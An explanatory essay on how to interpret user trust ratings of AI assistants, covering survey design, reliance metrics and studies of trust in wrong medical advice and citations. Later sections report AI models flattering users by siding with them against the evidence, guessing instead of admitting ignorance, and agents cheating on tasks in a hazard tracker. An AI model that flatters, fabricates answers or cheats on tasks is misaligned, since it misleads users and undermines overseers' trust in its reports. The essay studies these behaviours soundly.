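Suppose 100 people have tried assistants A and B. Ninety would give A a total of 60 and B a total of 40, while the other ten would give A 40 and B 80. Each person then settles on the one they prefer. If a survey asked people to rate only their main assistant, A would average 60 and B would average 80, because only the ten people who prefer B would rate it. If all 100 people rated both, A would average 58 and B would average 44.

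Departures can have the same effect. If a data leak drives away the users who care most about privacy, the average privacy rating among those who stay may go up. By contrast, when employers require staff to use an assistant, its average ratings can be lower because they include people who would rather use something else.

In practice, the results may also depend on who does the rating. The German university's chatbot earned more trust than ChatGPT only among people who used both. Having the same people rate both products removes differences between users, but it excludes anyone who has tried only one. Randomly assigning people to an assistant for a few weeks would be better still.

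Researchers would also need to give people the same tasks. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust in AI varies across systems, individuals and contexts. If people use assistant A for programming and assistant B for company, a five-point difference in their scores may reflect those uses more than the products.

### Comparing one year with another

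When a company tracks its total score over several years, both the product and its users can change. The company may replace the model but keep the product's name, and later users may be less enthusiastic than early ones. Suppose enthusiasts always give a total of 60 and everyone else gives 50. If enthusiasts fall from 80% of users to 40%, the average drops from 58 to 54 even though nobody has changed their rating.

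A shift from occasional to frequent use could also change how people answer the items. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, since its items worked the same way for people who used LLMs often and those who rarely did. But that scale measures acceptance and fear, so PT-LLM-8 would need its own test.

Gillespie and colleagues avoided the problem of a changing user base by surveying the general adult population. They compared results from 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, with results from the same countries about two years later.

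| Share of respondents who | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Were willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Felt worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |

Perceived trustworthiness fell in 13 of the 17 countries and willingness to rely fell in 12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Worry rose while trust fell, so a change in people's tendency to give high or low answers would not explain the results. Average perceived trustworthiness fell only modestly, from 4.8 to 4.6 out of 7. The percentages make the fall look larger because many people are close to the line between neutral and agreeing.

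These figures do not show that people lost trust in ChatGPT or other assistants. The 2022 survey had no questions about generative AI, so the comparison covers only AI in general, AI in healthcare and AI in human resources. The team changed some measures between the surveys and recalculated the scores from items that had stayed the same or nearly the same. Different people answered each time, so the results cannot show how many individuals changed their minds.

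The country figures give little support to Gillespie and colleagues' suggestion that people have become more cautious because they now use AI more and have seen its limitations. Between the two surveys, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 37% to 66% in the United States but only from 49% to 51% in Japan. Japan nevertheless had the largest fall in willingness to rely on AI, from 43% to 21%. Across all 17 countries, the published averages show almost no correlation between the rise in employees' use and the fall in willingness to rely. This check is crude because it covers only 17 countries, the team measured use slightly differently in the two years, and people also encounter AI outside work.

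The meaning of "AI" may also have changed. People asked about AI in general might have thought of film recommendations in 2022 and of a chatbot that invents sources in 2024. The team could test this by reporting the trend separately for each application. If trust fell for AI in general but held steady for AI in healthcare, which the survey described in detail, a change of meaning would be the more likely cause.

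Users' standards can also rise. Someone used to better models may give a 6 to an assistant they would have given an 8 two years earlier. To detect this, researchers could ask people in every survey to rate the same imaginary assistant, for example one that gets five answers in 100 wrong and keeps conversations for 30 days. If its average rating fell by half a point between surveys, a similar fall for real assistants would probably reflect stricter standards. The same description could help with comparisons between countries, because people in a country where high ratings are the habit should also rate the imaginary assistant higher.

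## Do high scores show that trust is warranted?

High scores cannot show that users are right to trust an assistant, even if the scale works identically for every group, product and year. A PT-LLM-8 total of 60 describes a user's perception of the assistant. Trust is warranted if it matches what the assistant and its developer are like, so researchers also need to measure the assistant.

The second measurement must cover the same quality and task as the rating. A test on general-knowledge questions cannot confirm the bookkeeper's 8 for accuracy on tax, and a perfect score on a tax test would not show that the assistant protects privacy. The two measurements also need a common unit. PT-LLM-8 does not tie its scores to error rates, so her 8 out of 10 does not mean she expects 80% of the answers to be right. A researcher could instead ask her how many of the next 100 tax answers she expects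 to be right, and then check those answers.

Low scores can be as appropriate as high ones. Scharowski and colleagues point out that distrust of an untrustworthy AI is warranted, and complain that researchers have paid distrust much less attention than trust. Average scores changed when the chatbot in their videos was blatantly incompetent, but that does not show whether a particular high score is deserved.

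### Two users with the same score

To find out whether people rely well on an assistant, researchers can count two kinds of mistake:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose the bookkeeper and a colleague both rate the same assistant's trustworthiness at 60 out of 80. Each asks it the same 100 tax questions, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The bookkeeper looks up any answer that seems odd, while her colleague judges answers by how well they read.

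| | Bookkeeper | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Total score (out of 80) | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 76 | 62 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 2 | 16 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 22.5% |
| Over-reliance | 10% | 80% |

Both accept 78 answers, so counting how often they follow the assistant wouldn't show the difference either. But only two of the answers the bookkeeper accepts are wrong, compared with 16, or about one in five, of those her colleague accepts.

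The colleague may even have an accurate belief about the assistant. He might say, correctly, that it gets about 80% of tax questions right, and accept about 80% of its answers, but he can't tell which ones to accept. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, using "calibration" in a narrow sense for estimating the average error rate correctly and "discrimination" for identifying which answers are wrong. In one of its examples, a model's confidence is well calibrated but discriminates so poorly that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers. Similarly, if the colleague became more suspicious and accepted only half of the answers, still without knowing which were wrong, his over-reliance would fall to about 50% but his under-reliance would rise to about 50%.

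PT-LLM-8 has no item on how well a user can spot mistakes, so it could not distinguish these two people. The two rates are also limited, because every mistake counts equally in them. Rejecting a right answer and then looking up the rule takes the bookkeeper a few minutes, while accepting a wrong answer could get a client fined.

### How well people judge an assistant's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how likely people thought LLM answers were to be right with how often they were right. They showed people in the United States questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the questions the team chose, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered 55% and 50% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly, and a version of GPT-4o answered 63% of trivia questions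 correctly. In the first experiment, 122 people judged 40 answers each.

People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The team measured the mismatch using the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, researchers group answers by the probability people gave them of being right, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right. They give another 40 answers a 50% chance, and 45% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

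The size of the overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The team chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the set probably contained more hard questions than people usually ask. Anyone who based their expectations on everyday use would have overestimated the models' accuracy on such a set.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions is less likely to explain this. The team measured it with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored about 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and 0.60 for PaLM 2. The models' own probabilities for the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These internal probabilities therefore contained much information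 about likely mistakes that users could not get from the explanations.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the team varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". An assistant could therefore raise its ratings for accuracy just by writing more.

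People paid attention to expressions of doubt. When the team kept only the judgements of explanations whose stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This was a reanalysis of existing answers, so the improvement still needs a direct test. The improvement also did not help participants get more questions right, because knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to people who can't look it up or ask someone who knows. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions.

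All three models are old, and current assistants make fewer mistakes on questions like these. The average overestimate may have shrunk, or become an underestimate if people's beliefs have not kept up. There is less reason to think people have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

### Trust in wrong medical advice

Medical advice is a harder test, because most patients cannot check an answer and a mistake can hurt them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors online. Four physicians rated the answers, and the team classed 56% as highly accurate and the rest as less accurate. In one experiment, 96 members of the public read a mix of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written each one.

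On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the trustworthiness of the accurate AI answers 4.26 on average, the less accurate AI answers 4.06, and the doctors' answers 3.85. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the less accurate ones to be valid. They were about as inclined to follow the less accurate AI answers (3.85) as the accurate ones (4.00).

These figures suggest that people barely noticed the difference in quality, but the difference was sometimes slight. An answer could count as less accurate even if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes". Members of the public can hardly be expected to reject answers that physicians only had doubts about.

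People judge advice much better when it is plainly bad. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. Ten gave accurate advice and five did not. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale for the inaccurate advice. Only 11% thought the chatbot was accurate when it told someone with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, but 36% accepted its suggestion that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration. On average, 23% of people considered each of the five bad answers accurate.

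The researchers judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without asking a clinician, and everyone read the exchanges in the same order. It is also unclear which of the survey's statements the trust rating came from. These weaknesses make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

Neither study recorded what people did with the advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants also rated each recommendation on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

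The clinicians accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations they saw (50% over-reliance) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16% under-reliance). The team counted 50 missing decisions as rejections; without them, the rates are 52% and 13%. Trust was 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale for wrong recommendations than for right ones.

| Study | Who rated the advice | How much less they trusted worse advice | Gap as a share of the scale's range |
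|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 members of the public | 0.20 points (scale of 1–5) | 5% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians | 0.77 points (scale of 1–7) | 13% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 115 members of the public | 2.01 points (scale of 1–7) | 33% |

The table suggests that ratings follow accuracy closely only when mistakes are easy to see. It does not show that the public judges medical advice better than clinicians do, because the studies used different errors.

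The clinicians' average results do not prove that they accepted advice they distrusted. The same averages could arise if half of them believed a wrong recommendation, trusted it fully and accepted it, while the other half recognized the error and gave it a low rating. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, though they still could, because they have a rating and a decision for nearly every recommendation. The AI was also wrong more often than right, which few real products would be, and participants learned after each case whether it had been right. Users of a better system might be less alert to its mistakes.

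### Trust in ChatGPT's citations

Researchers sometimes infer over-trust from ratings alone. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh how much they trusted ChatGPT overall and for each of 11 tasks. Of the task ratings, trust in its ability to provide sources correlated most strongly with overall trust, at 0.31. ChatGPT was known for inventing references, so Bouyzourn and Birch interpret the result as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

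On average, though, the students trusted ChatGPT less for sources than for any other task, at 2.19 out of 5, which suggests that many knew about the problem. One of the four students interviewed said he had stopped trusting it for more complex work after he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. A correlation of 0.31 means only that students who were less suspicious of the references also tended to trust ChatGPT more overall. The correlation would be the same if every student's trust in the references were one point lower.

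The correlation is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the correlations for trust in problem-solving (0.24) and in information-gathering (0.23) were almost as high, and with 115 students the differences could easily be due to chance. Perceived expertise, which the students rated separately from the tasks, correlated with overall trust at 0.55. To show over-trust, the researchers would have had to check a sample of ChatGPT's references and ask the students how many they expected to be real.

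### When flattery raises the score

Ratings can also go up because an assistant tells people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, first measured how common this is and found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel. When the community had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

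In one of the 2025 preprint's experiments, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post on which the forum's top-voted comment clearly blamed the writer. They then read an AI reply that either backed them or agreed with the community. Those who read the flattering reply gave the AI scores about 6% higher for both performance trust and moral trust. If the community was right, people trusted the AI more when its judgement was worse, though Reddit's verdict is a debatable standard for a family quarrel.

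Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the version that treated their actions as justified scored it 8% higher for performance trust and 9% higher for moral trust, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also felt more in the right, by about one point out of seven, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

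The comparison chatbot was told to find fault, so the higher ratings may partly reflect annoyance with a critical chatbot rather than a liking for flattery. A third version that weighed both sides could separate these two explanations. The live experiment shows that taking the user's side changes ratings, but it doesn't show that the users were mistaken, because nobody knew who was to blame in these conflicts.

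If flattery raises both trust and influence, lowering trust might weaken the influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who each talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, some saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of the warnings also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

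The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two explicit warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered performance trust by 0.11. They had no reliable effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. The chatbot's advice swayed users about as much with the warnings as without them, but a company that looked only at trust scores might conclude that the warnings had made users suitably cautious.

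The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 of a standard deviation, only slightly less than they lowered performance trust. The 95% confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, and the team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The warnings may have weakened the chatbot's influence a little. Ibrahim and colleagues measured influence by what people reported right after the conversation, so it is unknown whether anyone later apologised.

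### How strongly trust predicts reliance

The most direct estimate comes from the TAIGHA study of health advice, in which trust scores, collected after people had decided, correlated at 0.35 with whether they switched to the AI's recommendation. If half of all people switched and half had high scores, that correlation would mean that about 68% of high scorers switched, compared with 32% of low scorers. This difference is useful for predicting the behaviour of a large group, but a prediction for any one person would be wrong about a third of the time.

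A trust score can predict whether people will follow advice without predicting whether they will follow it wisely. Suppose high scorers accept 10 percentage points more of an assistant's answers than low scorers do, whether the answers are right or wrong. Out of 1,000 answers from an assistant that is right 95% of the time, they accept 95 more right answers and five more wrong ones. With an assistant that is right 60% of the time, they accept 60 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones. In both cases, the rate of under-reliance falls by 10 percentage points and the rate of over-reliance rises by 10, but higher trust does much more good with the more accurate assistant.

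A trust score would predict good reliance only if users who scored higher were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Choudhury and colleagues' exploratory results suggest that other traits may matter more. The gap between trust in right and wrong recommendations was larger among clinicians who had over ten years of experience and among those who were more self-confident. The gap did not clearly depend on how much clinicians had trusted AI at the start. The study had only 68 participants, so these results are hypotheses for a larger study to test.

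### Ratings beside current test results

Leading assistants currently differ a great deal on tests of particular qualities. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

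The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guessed most often of the four models above and cheated least often of these five. A user who gives it a high total could be right to trust it not to cheat but wrong to trust it not to guess. PT-LLM-8 has no item on cheating, and someone who only chats with an assistant would have little chance to see it cheat in long tasks.

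Even the results on guessing do not exactly match the accuracy item. Suppose assistant A can't answer 20 questions out of 100 and guesses on 60% of those, while assistant B can't answer 60 and guesses on 20%. Each gives 12 wrong answers. Users might reasonably rate A higher because it answers more questions correctly, or B higher because it guesses less often when it doesn't know the answer.

Users' ratings may not follow such differences. In the comparison by Hannig and colleagues, people noticed fewer hallucinations from the German university's chatbot than from ChatGPT, although tests gave little reason to think it was more accurate. Neither that study nor the experiments on medical advice, flattery and explanations included any of the models in these 2026 tests, so they cannot show whether users of Gemini 4 Argon expect fewer made-up answers than users of GPT-6.2 Astra.

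To match the two kinds of data, researchers would need many assistants as well as many users. With only four assistants, users guessing at random would rank them in the correct order one time in 24. People should also rate the same versions and settings that were tested. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, but many people use assistants at lower settings.

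### What the scores are good for

Trust scores register changes in belief. The explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust by a small but detectable amount, which is useful to a developer or regulator testing a label. But a score alone doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. Suppose a developer asks users before and after an update how many of an assistant's next 100 tax answers will be wrong, and their average estimate falls from ten to five. If tests show that errors also fell from ten to five, the rise in trust is warranted. If the assistant still gets ten wrong, the update made it more convincing without making it more accurate.

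Scores may also help to predict who will use an assistant, though much of the evidence concerns intentions rather than actual use. In the flattery experiments, the chatbot that people trusted more was also the one they said they were more likely to use again. Among the Edinburgh students, those who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the others did (3.43 against 2.85 out of 5). They may have used it more because they trusted it, or come to trust it through good experiences. A survey that measured trust first and then counted conversations over the following month would better test whether scores predict use.

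Ratings are probably most useful for finding where users' expectations differ from an assistant's actual performance. Suppose tests show that an assistant gets 3% of questions about income tax wrong and 20% of those about inheritance tax. If users expect about 3% in both cases, the developer knows which answers need a warning or a link to the official rules. If users expect 20% in both, they are probably wasting time checking income tax answers. From the error rates alone, the developer could learn what to fix in the assistant, but not which of these mistaken beliefs users hold.
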